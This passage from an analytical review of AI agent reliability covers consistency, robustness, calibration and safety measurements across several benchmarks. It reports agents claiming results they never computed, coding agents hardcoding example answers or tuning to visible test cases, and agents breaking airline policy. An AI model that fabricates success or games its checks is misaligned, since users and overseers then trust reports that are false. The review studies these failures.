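- **Robustness** is how much of its success rate survives a change in conditions.
- **Predictability** is how well its stated confidence matches its actual success.
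- **Safety** is how rarely it breaks rules, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. The researchers keep safety separate because an average could hide rare but serious harm.

For consistency of results, they run each task several times and convert its success rate *p* into a score:

outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

| Success rate on a task | Calculation | Outcome consistency |
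|---|---|---|
| 50% | (1.0 − 1)² | 0 |
| 80% | (1.6 − 1)² | 0.36 |
| 100% | (2.0 − 1)² | 1 |

An agent that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36 because the score is based on how often two runs end the same way. Two runs of that agent have a 68% chance of matching (0.8² + 0.2²), while two coin tosses match 50% of the time. The formula rescales the chance of a match so that a coin toss scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1.

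An agent's score is the average over all its tasks. Agent A from the first section, with a 75% chance on every task, scores 0.25. Agent B, which always fails the same quarter of the tasks, scores 1, because failing every time is also consistent. The February version gave every task with mixed results a score of 0, even one with four successes in five runs, so its consistency figures are too low.

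### Consistency lagged behind accuracy

GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% of GAIA questions correctly, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. An agent whose scores match GPT-5.2's answered 33.2% correctly. Accuracy nearly doubled from the older model to the newer one, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60.

Part of this lag comes from how consistency is calculated. On GAIA, the weakest agent was right 12.9% of the time and the most accurate agent 79.2% of the time, yet both scored 0.84 for outcome consistency. The weakest agent was consistent because it nearly always failed. If a model starts to solve some of these tasks occasionally, its consistency score falls even though it has become more useful.

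The published τ-bench scores are detailed enough to work out where the failures were. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829. The paper describes five runs per task, or 130 in total, but no whole number of successes out of 130 gives 79.5%. Both figures fit exactly if each task was run three times, with 62 successes in 78 runs and both successes and failures on five tasks. The scores in Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* also fit three runs per task.

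| Reconstructed from the published scores | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs out of 78 | 31 | 16 |
| Tasks with mixed results out of 26 | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks failed every time | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |
| Failed runs on tasks with mixed results | 7 or 10 | 7 or 10 |

The newer model had about half as many failures, and nearly all of the improvement came from tasks that GPT-5.2 had failed every time. Failures on tasks with mixed results fell little, if at all, so their share of all failures rose from between 23% and 32% to between 44% and 63%. By Lee's argument about mixed results, errors on tasks that agents can already do make up a larger share of the remaining failures as agents gain ability. But with only 26 tasks and three runs of each, one or two lucky runs would change these shares noticeably.

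The agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and their costs on GAIA varied a lot. A different order isn't an error in itself, and the researchers suggest leaving this measure out where variety is welcome, as in brainstorming.

The researchers also turned off random word choice in the models that allowed it, so agents may be less consistent under normal settings than they were in these tests.

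### Three kinds of change

To test robustness, the researchers changed one thing at a time and divided the new success rate by the old one. An agent whose success rate falls from 60% to 45% scores 0.75. They capped the score at 1, so an agent that does better after a change still scores 1.

The test software injected a fault into each tool call with a probability of 0.2. Three quarters of the faults were timeouts, server errors or refusals for sending too many requests. Most of the others were failed network connections, and a few were incomplete or garbled data.

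To test changed formats, the software renamed fields and rewrote dates and times without changing their meaning. On τ-bench, for instance, `flight_number` became `flightNumber` and 14:00 became 2:00 PM. The software also renamed some of the tools' parameters, and the agent had to use the new names.

GPT-4o wrote five versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In one GAIA-style example, the original request is for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, according to the latest census. A reworded version begins "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"

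Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists the scores of all 15 agents.

| Change on GAIA | Median score | Lowest score | Agents that lost more than a tenth of their success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1 of 15 |
| Changed formats | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0 of 15 |
| Rewording | 0.82 | 0.66 | 11 of 15 |

Most agents coped with faults and new formats but did worse when the same question was reworded. Even the agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA fell from 68.5% to about 53% when questions were reworded. The one agent that handled faults badly appears to be GPT-5.2, which fell from 33% to about 21%.

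On τ-bench, rewording did little harm to most of the leading models. GPT-5.5 did no worse on reworded requests, but it did worse when formats changed, scoring 0.92. The researchers say rewording matters little here because an airline request leads to a small set of possible tool calls however the customer phrases it. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search, and each later step builds on the results.

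### Is sensitivity to wording an ordinary error?

As the first section argued, an agent that fails only because a request was paraphrased is making something close to an ordinary error. The same is true when it fails because of typos or abbreviations, which are common in language models' training text.

The fall on GAIA may have other causes, however, because a rewording can change the question. One version of the Eiffel Tower example asks for "recent" census data instead of the most recent. It also names France and Paris, which saves the agent two steps. GAIA accepts only answers that match its key almost exactly, so if a rewording loosens a detail, an agent can answer the new question correctly and still be marked wrong. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve all the information, but the only automatic filter they describe removed versions shorter than ten characters.

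Memorization may also have inflated scores on the original wording. Copies of GAIA's questions and answers are online, so a model could have seen them in training and recalled some answers. Rewording would make recall harder and so lower the success rate.

Sensitivity to wording also accounts for only a minority of failures, at least for GPT-5.5. Its score of 0.91 on GAIA means that rewording lowered its success rate from about 63% to 57%. Its failure rate therefore rose from 37% to 43%, so six of every seven failures on the reworded tasks would probably have occurred with the original wording too. Changing the wallpaper and icons in the desktop experiments had a similarly modest effect.

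### How hard were the other tests?

The fault test may have been much milder than its fault probability of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent receives an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so all three fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the real code worked this way, the agent got an error on about 2% of its calls, and a run with ten calls had about a one-in-five chance of including any errors. According to the paper's text, however, the agent itself retries failed calls, which would be a harder test.

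*ReliabilityBench* (2026) reports less reassuring results, though it tested older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping tasks, success fell from 96.9% to 88.1% under small changes. Among the tool faults, limits on the number of requests lowered success the most.

Agents that complete few tasks to begin with can also have high robustness scores. In Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the model succeeds 20.5% of the time and scores 1.00 for robustness to both faults and rewording. It could still do the few tasks it could do before, but that isn't evidence of reliability on the rest.

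The format changes were mild as well. Models that write software have been trained on many examples of both `flight_number` and `flightNumber`, so success here shows that agents can handle familiar variation. The researchers warn that their tests cover only a small part of the changes agents encounter in use. They did not test a reorganized database, a new version of a tool's programming interface, or documents with a changed layout. Near-perfect scores on these tests therefore can't show that novelty failures are rare. Larger changes to tools or subject matter need separate experiments.

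### Agents often can't tell which runs failed

An unreliable agent would be easier to use if it could flag its probable mistakes. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100, with the full record of the run still in its input.

Calibration compares average confidence with the actual success rate. If an agent gives 80% confidence to a hundred runs and 80 of them succeed, it is perfectly calibrated. Discrimination measures whether confidence separates successes from failures. Its score is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5.

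An agent can be well calibrated but bad at distinguishing its successful runs from its failures. If it succeeds in 80% of its runs and reports 80% confidence every time, its calibration is perfect, but a user with time to check only 20 runs out of 100 can't use the confidence scores to choose which ones.

Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, especially Claude, but discrimination has improved less reliably. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.72 on τ-bench, although the newer figure is based on just 16 failed runs. On GAIA, it fell from 0.80 to 0.76. The most accurate agent on GAIA had a discrimination score of only 0.57, while an agent that answered about a quarter of the questions correctly scored 0.76.

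The researchers also tested discarding the τ-bench runs with the lowest confidence. For most models, this worked about as well as discarding runs at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed even a modest ability to identify their own failures.

Many ordinary errors would produce this pattern. An agent that overlooks a 12:40 arrival has no reason to doubt its booking, and asking how confident it is won't necessarily make it reopen the page. Trinh and colleagues found the same problem in GPT models. A novelty failure can be just as hard for the agent to notice, since the unwanted ticket in the first section also came from an action that looked routine. Low discrimination therefore doesn't show which kind of error is more common, but it does mean that an agent's confidence is a poor way to decide which results a person should check.

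### Wrong refunds and other violations

To assess safety, GPT-4o read the record of each τ-bench run and checked whether the agent had broken a rule by changing a booking without permission, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping an identity check, or letting a customer persuade it to ignore the airline's policy. It also rated how severe each violation was.

Wrong amounts were the most common violation for every model, such as refunding more than the customer paid or issuing a credit of the wrong value. These are mostly ordinary errors by the definition used here, because working out a refund from a fare and a written policy is a standard part of customer service. The airline's rules may be new to the agent, but they are in its instructions.

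Violations have become much rarer. Claude 3 Haiku committed at least one in 64% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 6%. GPT-5.2 was already at 5%, so the rate did not improve from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5.

Severe violations were rare too, but mainly because violations of any kind were rare. The researchers weighted each violating run by its worst violation, with 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. GPT-5.5's violating runs averaged 0.60. If the figures come from 78 runs, five runs contained a violation, and at least one of those violations must have been high severity, because five medium ones would average only 0.5. One severe violation in 78 simulated conversations is too little to estimate a rate from, and the difference between one in 100 and one in 10,000 would matter a great deal to an airline handling thousands of bookings a day.

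GPT-4o's judgments are a weak point because GPT-4o is far older than the best models it judged. The researchers also list their reliance on a language-model judge as a limitation.

### Would enough capability make agents reliable anyway?

A sceptic could argue that reliability needs no separate work because it will follow if models keep getting better. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully report 100% confidence every time.

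The researchers agree that this holds for a perfect agent, but they reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that people keep building harder benchmarks as models improve. Until agents are perfect, two with the same accuracy can be as different to work with as Agents A and B. Users can learn which tasks Agent B always fails and hand those to a person, but they can't predict where Agent A will fail next. An agent can also do well on a benchmark's exact wording but much worse when a user rephrases the request.

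The point about harder benchmarks is the weaker part of this reply. A company that wants an agent to process refunds doesn't care whether the agent fails a harder test. On a narrow job, accuracy could come close enough to perfect for the objection to hold. The consistency formula also rises with accuracy there, to 0.81 for an agent with a 95% chance of success on every task and 0.96 for one with a 99% chance.

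But results from the two GPT models suggest that greater capability doesn't reduce every kind of failure at the same rate. GPT-5.5 could do most of the airline requests that GPT-5.2 had always failed, yet it still gave mixed results on five of the 26. More capability may eventually fix those too, but the number of mistakes on tasks the agent can already do hardly changed between these two models.

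## Unfamiliar tools and environments: what happens when test conditions differ from training

The format changes in the Princeton tests were mild, and outsiders don't know what data any of the 15 models learned from. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by training their own agents on a known set of tasks and then making larger changes to the tasks. They call this setting OpenAgent.

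The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, and gave it 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing. One tool turns a place's name into coordinates, another turns coordinates into a phone number, and a third turns a phone number into a name. Others return ticket prices, districts, categories or distances. Finding a phone number from a name takes two calls, one to get the coordinates and one to get the number. The researchers replaced all names and phone numbers with random strings so that the model couldn't answer from memory.

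They trained two versions on 6,050 synthetic examples and tested them on 880 questions about other places. In supervised training, the model imitated worked examples in which every tool call succeeded. In reinforcement learning, it attempted the questions itself and received a reward, mostly for correct answers. With the familiar tools, the supervised version answered 82.3% of the questions correctly and the reinforcement-learning version 91.4%, compared with 29.3% for the original model.

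### Renamed tools, misleading names and reversed steps

The researchers then changed one thing at a time. These four tests are the most useful for separating a change of appearance from a change that matters:

- **Renamed tool:** `get_adult_cost_by_name` became `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, or a meaningless label such as `Tool_r6t7`. The description still explained what the tool did.
- **Misleading name:** `search_map_coordinates` kept its name, but its new description stated that it returned only the Eiffel Tower's coordinates, as a connection test. A new tool did the old job.
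- **Altered rule:** The adult-price tool had always returned half the original price. Its description now stated that it returned a tenth.
- **Reversed dependency:** The lookups ran in the opposite direction. A tool that turned names into phone numbers, for instance, replaced the one that had turned phone numbers into names.

The table shows each version's accuracy at the end of training and how many percentage points it lost. Where the researchers changed several tools separately, the figure is the average.

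| Change | Supervised | Points lost | Reinforcement | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | | 91.4% | |
| Tool renamed with synonyms | 78.5% | 4 | 90.3% | 1 |
| Tool given a meaningless name | 65.2% | 17 | 86.0% | 5 |
| Misleading name | 49.8% | 32 | 68.7% | 23 |
| Altered price rule | 72.7% | 10 | 92.4% | none |
| Reversed dependency | 39.7% | 43 | 43.6% | 48 |
| Error message naming a substitute tool | 57.3% | 25 | 89.1% | 2 |
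| Empty result, with a substitute available | 55.2% | 27 | 62.5% | 29 |
| Request padded with small talk | 75.2% | 7 | 61.0% | 30 |
| Medical services instead of places | 59.2% | 23 | 87.8% | 4 |

A new name alone did little harm if it still made sense. The misleading name, the closest equivalent to the "hold" command that charges a card, did much more harm. Reversing the lookups did the most harm, and reinforcement learning gave no protection against it. Both versions often behaved as if the old order still applied, although the documentation stated the new one.

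Lv and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches a model to read tool descriptions and react to feedback, while supervised training teaches it to follow a script. The table mostly supports this, but the comparison isn't quite even, because the reinforcement-trained model had received simple error codes during training, which made error messages less new to it. It also did much worse than the supervised model on requests padded with small talk. Those requests were probably unlike only what the model saw in the last stage of training, since language models have seen small talk before but the training questions contained nothing like it.

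These experiments control only the last stage of training, because nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what Qwen was trained on before them. One result suggests that this last stage caused many of the failures. The original model scored 20.2% on the reversed tools. After 400 steps of supervised training, its score on them had fallen to 13.4%, even though it scored 80.8% on the familiar tools. By 800 steps its score on the reversed tools had risen to 39.7%, so the size of the effect depends a lot on when training stops.

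The researchers also replaced the simulated distance tool with a real mapping service and retrained both versions. The same patterns appeared, so they don't come only from the artificial tools.

### Practising with disturbances

To reduce these losses, Lv and colleagues changed the supervised training data so that 30% of the examples were disturbed versions of the originals. Some contained unexpected feedback followed by the right correction, some contained a fatal error followed by a refusal to answer, and others had renamed or reworded tools.

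The next table shows the accuracy each model lost, as a percentage of its accuracy under familiar conditions. The last column shows the share of impossible tasks that each model correctly declined after a necessary tool failed permanently.

| Training data | Loss from a misleading name | Loss when sent to another tool | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean examples only | 50.4% | 45.3% | 0.2% |
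| All three disturbances | 4.1% | 5.3% | 99.6% |
| Unexpected feedback only | 30.1% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors only | 38.9% | 36.5% | 99.2% |
| Renamed tools only | 14.9% | 34.2% | 2.1% |

The full remedy works very well on these tests, and the last three rows show why. Practice with fatal errors taught the model to refuse but did little to help it switch tools. Practice with unexpected feedback did the opposite. The researchers generated the disturbances without using the test's exact variations, but the broad types overlap, so the remedy worked largely by making those situations familiar. The results are weak evidence that the model would cope with a kind of change nobody had thought to include in the practice.

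It is unclear how much the remedy helps with reversed dependencies, where the lookups run backwards. The paper reports that the remedy cut the loss on this test from 28.0% to 9.8%. But in its detailed results, the supervised model lost 51.8% of its accuracy on this test and 28.0% on the medical tasks. The reported improvement may therefore be from the medical test.

### Training in one environment and testing in another

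OpenAgent mostly changes one part of a familiar environment. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) moves agents to entirely different environments. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five settings, then tested them in all five. The settings were a simulated online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), text-based Minecraft crafting (TextCraft), text-based household chores (ALFWorld) and a simple grid world (BabyAI).

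| Average gain over the untrained model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Same environment as in training | 50.7 points | 41.5 points |
| Other environments | 3.3 points | 3.4 points |

Agents coped much better with harder tasks in the same environment. Training the 7B model only on the shop's easy tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. This supports treating a new booking on a known kind of site as familiar, even when the details differ. Most of the learned skill didn't transfer to new environments, which change what the agent sees, which actions it can take and what it needs to know.

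How much training in one environment helped in another depended on what the two had in common. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's shop score from 28.6 to 47.1, because both involve writing good searches and picking facts out of long results. Training on BabyAI lowered it to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on BabyAI's list of available actions, which the shop doesn't provide.

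However, a small gain elsewhere isn't the same as a novelty failure. The untrained models were already poor at most of these tasks, so some of their failures in a new environment must come from a lack of skill. The BabyAI result is stronger evidence because the model lost ability it had before.

Training in a second environment fixed most of the problem. After training on the shop and then on TextCraft, the 7B model scored 86.3 on the shop and 82.5 on TextCraft, about as well as models specialized for each.

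### Novelty failures that look like ordinary errors

In one of OpenAgent's altered-rule tests, the supervised model had to calculate the original price of a ticket. The tool returned 18.8, and the model correctly noted that this was now a tenth of the original. It then wrote that 18.8 divided by 0.1 is 94.0, but the right answer is 188. Dividing by 0.2, the factor it had learned for child tickets, gives 94.0. The model's final answer contained both numbers.

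Someone reading that run without knowing how the model was trained would call it an arithmetic slip. Other failures in the same experiments would get equally ordinary labels:

- When an error message stated that a tool now required "mode=3", the supervised model invented a meaning for the new mode and made an irrelevant lookup. In the terminal study, this would probably count as a misread output.
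- When the distance tool was unavailable, the supervised model reported that it had calculated a distance of 10,343.2 metres. This would count as fabricated success.
- In the same situation, the reinforcement version sometimes acknowledged the failure, assumed a distance of 10,000 metres and gave that as its answer.

The main difficulty in counting ordinary errors and novelty failures separately is that novelty can cause errors that look ordinary. The terminal and web audits had no familiar version of each task for comparison, so novelty could have caused some of the errors that looked ordinary in them.

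A controlled experiment can at least estimate how many failures a change caused. If an agent fails a share *f*₀ of its tasks under familiar conditions and a larger share *f*₁ after the change, and the change rescues none of the tasks it failed before, then the share of the new failures that the change caused is

(*f*₁ − *f*₀) / *f*₁

With misleading names, the supervised model's failure rate rose from 17.7% to 50.2%, so the change caused about 65% of the failures. For the reinforcement version, the share is about 72%, and it rises to 85% with reversed lookups. Someone auditing the same runs could easily attribute nearly all of the failures to misused tools and unchecked assumptions.

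Xi and colleagues had GPT-5 mini sort failed runs into eight types: misread instructions, guessing or fabrication, invalid actions, badly ranked constraints, confirmation bias, inconsistent memory, faulty logic or arithmetic, and stopping wrongly. The same eight types covered both familiar and unfamiliar environments. Only their proportions changed, and sometimes not by much. In SearchQA, guessing accounted for 23.8% of failures among agents trained there and 21.2% among agents trained elsewhere. In the shop, however, inconsistent memory rose from 4.3% of failures to 21.9%. Forgetting a search just made seems like an ordinary error, but here inconsistent memory's share of failures was about five times as large when the environment was new.

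*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026), a Samsung study from August 2026, looks like further evidence, with a complication. An agent using the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B completed 16.4% of one set of tasks but only about 2% of a second set with unfamiliar tool schemas, which list each tool's parameters and the type of value each one takes. Only 27% of the failed runs in the second set contained the errors being studied, which were calling an unsuitable tool or making up a value the user hadn't provided. Most failed in other ways, including malformed calls, invented tools, refusals to make a necessary call, and values of the wrong type, such as text where the tool required a whole number.

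These all look like ordinary tool misuse. But the schemas were new to the error detector that Vijayvargiya and Lokesh had trained, and not necessarily to the agent, Qwen3-4B. They didn't train the agent on either set, and the second set came from ToolAlpaca, a collection of tool-use tasks published in 2023 that Qwen's developers could have included in its training data. The second set was also harder, with conversations that averaged 12.4 turns and ran to as many as 32. The fall from 16.4% to 2% therefore can't measure the effect of novelty, although the study does show how a small agent fails when a set of tools is too difficult for it.

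### An ordinary error that looks like novelty

The opposite confusion also occurs. A high score on known examples followed by a low score on new ones is the classic sign of a distribution shift. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of this pattern. The researchers asked coding agents to build other agents for jobs such as translating scientific PDFs or answering questions about a database. Each coding agent received a written requirement and two example cases, and could test its work on those examples as it went. The researchers then ran the finished product on six new cases.

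Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each attempted ten of these jobs. In 11 of the 50 runs, the product scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples. Those 11 products averaged 9.9 on the new cases.

The new cases differed from the examples but tested what the written requirement asked for. The coding agents had that requirement but built programs to fit the examples instead. One agent wrote the answers to its two examples into the program. This is much closer to the neglected specifications in the terminal study than to a novelty failure. The programs met unfamiliar inputs only because the agents had built them so narrowly.

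Other results in the study support this. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also had to add features to existing agents in ten jobs, and in eight of them its final version still broke a requirement that the feedback had identified as broken. In a third group of jobs, the coding agents had to improve a working agent's benchmark score. The example tasks and the new tasks came from the same pool, with no deliberate difference between them, yet the average gain was 13.1 points on the examples and 1.8 on the new tasks. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote instructions to look for keywords from the visible types of task. The resulting agent gained 59.4 points on the examples and lost 15.1 on the new tasks.

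Some of the low scores probably reflect a lack of skill. Even the best model averaged only 19.1 on the new cases when building agents from scratch. In the runs the researchers traced, 58% of attempts at new cases failed a basic validity check, mostly because the product crashed or ran out of time. Selecting the 11 runs with the highest example scores also exaggerates the gap a little, since some of those scores will have been due to luck. When Wang and colleagues repeated all ten jobs with more time per case, the scores were 70.3 on the last test of the examples and 31.5 on the new cases, which is a smaller gap but still a large one.

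The agents also seem able to do better sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol did one feature-adding job three times under the same conditions and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5.

### Do the newest models have the same weakness?

The 23-point and 48-point drops should not be applied directly to leading models. The Qwen agents in the training experiments had 3 to 7 billion parameters and had trained on a dozen tools or in a single environment. Leading models are far larger and train on a much wider range of tools. Varied training nearly eliminated some of the losses in OpenAgent, so those losses are probably much smaller in leading models. In the Princeton tests, most leading models coped well with renamed fields and parameters.

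Size alone doesn't seem to be enough, though. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested leading models of the time on a grid game with hidden rules. The player has to collect three keys and leave through a door, but sees only the nearby squares, sometimes incorrectly. Some tiles turn into a key, a hazard or nothing, depending on a rule the player isn't told. Every 25 steps the conditions can change, and every 50 steps the player jumps to another part of the grid.

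GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash won between 22% and 50% of their games, depending on the model and grid size. Qwen3-235B, which has more than 30 times as many parameters as the OpenAgent model but ran without extended reasoning, won at most 2%. Some agents failed to adjust after a change or settled too early on a guess about the hidden rules, which would count as a false premise in an audit.

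These scores reflect difficulty and luck as well as novelty. For example, the map starts with only two of the three keys, so the player has to get the last one from a tile whose contents are partly random. A fairer test of novelty would compare the scores with those of people, or with the agent's own scores on a version of the game whose rules it knew.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the agent has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. The games don't require language or outside knowledge, and the score depends on how efficiently the agent plays compared with people. People could solve all of the environments, while leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

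That changed within six months. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% with the organisation's standard scaffold, which lets the model carry forward notes that it selects. With a scaffold from OpenAI, the same model scored 99.9%, according to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100%, again with a special set-up, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The winner of this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition, which required entries to run offline, scored 72.56%.

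Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same type of game, so games too unfamiliar for it to work out can't explain most of the points it lost with the standard scaffold. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's finding that the model outperformed people on 96% of the levels. It did this partly by writing itself compact notes on how each mechanism moved and which control operated it.

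So the best models can now handle some new situations, at least in games like these. Marcus doubts that this ability will be as robust on open-ended real tasks. According to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), users were reporting failures even as the model reached its perfect score.

Another reason for caution is that an agent playing ARC-AGI-3 can see that it doesn't know the rules. It therefore explores, and a wrong move only makes it somewhat less efficient. With the "hold" command and OpenAgent's misleading names, the agent has a habit that seems to apply and no obvious reason to explore. To avoid buying the unwanted ticket, it would have to question, before its first attempt, something that had worked on every earlier booking site.

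## Everyday tasks and easy questions: errors the newest models still make

Two tests from November 2026 gave recent models tasks that should involve few surprises. One has agents run everyday errands, such as choosing a restaurant or answering a clinic's email. The other is an exam of questions that most people find easy.

### Errands in a messy folder

The errands come from *ShellBench*, a benchmark that compares five scaffolds. The OpenClaw Foundation, which makes one of the five, led the project. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) built it from about 10.5 million requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share. They grouped similar requests and had GPT-6.1 Sol describe a typical scenario for each of the largest groups. Developers then turned scenarios like these into 100 tasks, adding the emails, calendars, receipts and saved web pages that might be on a user's computer.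 The median workspace holds 188 files, some of them out of date.

In one task, the agent has to pick a restaurant for four friends, and only one option meets all the requirements. It also has to write a short note naming the files it used to decide. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but according to a newer email it has closed for a private event. Another has a free table, but at the wrong branch. One guest can't eat shellfish, one can't eat sesame, and the user must be back online by 8:45.

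Twelve models attempted every task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. All but one ran in all five scaffolds, for a total of 53,100 runs. On 90 of the tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol graded the result against a list of typically seven or eight criteria. Some criteria concern correctness and others safety, such as keeping a private calendar entry out of a reply. A run passes only if it meets every criterion.

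GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 62.5% of its runs, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 (61.9%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (61.4%). The newer GPT-6.2 Astra did not take part. The results for all 12 models together were:

| Result | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 23,552 | 44.4% |
| Failed on correctness only | 21,197 | 39.9% |
| Failed on correctness and safety | 5,751 | 10.8% |
| Failed on safety only | 2,589 | 4.9% |
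| Judge could not decide | 11 | under 0.1% |

So 15.7% of runs failed a safety criterion. For the three leading models the figure was between 9.4% and 12.2%.

Not all of these runs did something dangerous. In the 20 tasks meant for public release, the most common safety failure was a plan that didn't make sure someone would collect a child from school. This happened in 79.5% of attempts at that task, but the figure includes answers that never mentioned the pickup. Six of the ten most common safety failures in these tasks also count omissions, so they partly measure whether an answer is complete. Other failures could cost money, such as recommending a duplicate or incorrect payment, which happened in 40.3% of attempts at a task about freight charges.

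### What the agents got wrong

In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place, but only 152 passed. 331 failed only because the note didn't name all the required files. The user had asked for the exact files behind the decision, so leaving one out looks like the neglected specifications in the terminal study, which are ordinary errors. But the grading was also stricter than the request. It required five particular records, and an agent that used four to decide and listed those four had done what the user asked.

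Koc and colleagues rescored the runs without the criteria about naming sources and outdated information. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 62.5% to 74.7%, so about a third of its failures came only from those criteria. Across the 12 models, that share ranged from 21% to 35%.

Most of these failures are probably ordinary errors, apart from those created by strict grading. The agent had the current record somewhere in its workspace, and telling a new notice from an old one is routine office work. This kind of workspace may also be familiar to the models, because Parsewave, the company behind the method for building the tasks, has used it to make training tasks for leading AI labs.

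The remaining failures are harder to classify, because a failed criterion identifies a fault in the finished work without showing what caused it. An agent that recommends paying an invoice a second time may have overlooked the first payment, misread it or never opened the file.

### The same errand three times

GPT-6 Astra attempted each task three times with everything held constant. It solved 75.1% of tasks at least once and 48.8% all three times, so its results were mixed on about 26%. Tasks with mixed results account for about a third of its failed runs and 30% of failed runs across all 12 models. The 30% figure is about twice the share in Lee's Toolathlon data, which came from different tasks and weaker models.

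Some of this inconsistency comes from the judge. When the researchers had it grade 40 unchanged pieces of work repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. Human annotators who checked a sample of its verdicts on single criteria agreed with 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. On safety, they agreed with only 10 of 17 fails, so the true rate of safety failures could well be lower than 15.7%. The sample can't be used to correct the headline figures, though, because it wasn't drawn to match the full set of runs.

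More reasoning helped some models a great deal. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.8% of its runs at the lowest effort and 48.9% at the highest, so it evidently could do many of the tasks it had been failing. The three leading models gained only three or four points, so a larger reasoning budget doesn't fix most of their remaining failures.

The choice of scaffold had little effect on average. The five scaffolds' mean pass rates ranged from 42.9% to 45.2%, and the choice of model explained 95.7% of the variation in scores, while the scaffold explained 0.4%. But the range of models was very wide, and among the five best models, the scaffold explained 16.5% of the variation.

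Particular pairings of model and harness did matter. All three OpenAI models did worst in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 53.2% of its runs there and 64.7% in Hermes, on the same tasks. Unfamiliar tools are at best part of the explanation, because Sol did about as well in Hermes and Pi, which OpenAI doesn't make either, as in OpenAI's own Codex.

A model can also make different mistakes in two scaffolds even when its overall pass rates are similar. Sol's overall pass rates in Codex and OpenClaw were within a point of each other. But in the restaurant task, failing to name its sources was Sol's only error in eight of nine attempts in Codex and in one of nine in OpenClaw.

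### Questions that had already caught a model out

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions, which they had to answer directly, without tools or an agent scaffold. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

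*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes 136 families of four questions, each with one original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The main score is much stricter because it extends pass^4 to whole families, so a model must answer all four versions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. On this measure the five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

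If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right for only about 61% of families. The top models did far better, so their mistakes must cluster in certain families. This suggests specific weaknesses more than slips that could happen on any question.

The researchers chose the questions in a way that makes weak spots easy to find. They collected errors that people had shared on social media and used these to decide which skills to test. They then wrote new questions and tried each one four times on five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They kept a question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong and reviewers agreed that it was simple, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a failure would look absurd.

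This filter removes the questions that models answer reliably. If all five models answer a question correctly 99% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 20 attempts is only 18%. If they answer correctly 95% of the time, the chance is 64%. The exam therefore overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general.

The filter is less of a problem for the conclusion that some weaknesses have persisted from one generation of models to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra is newer than the five screening models and could have had none of their weaknesses, but it still failed the strict test on about one family in 13.

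However, people would not score perfectly either. The researchers aimed for tasks that a majority of people can complete, and people who have to count mugs correctly 16 times in a row will sometimes make a mistake.

### Easy for people, familiar to models

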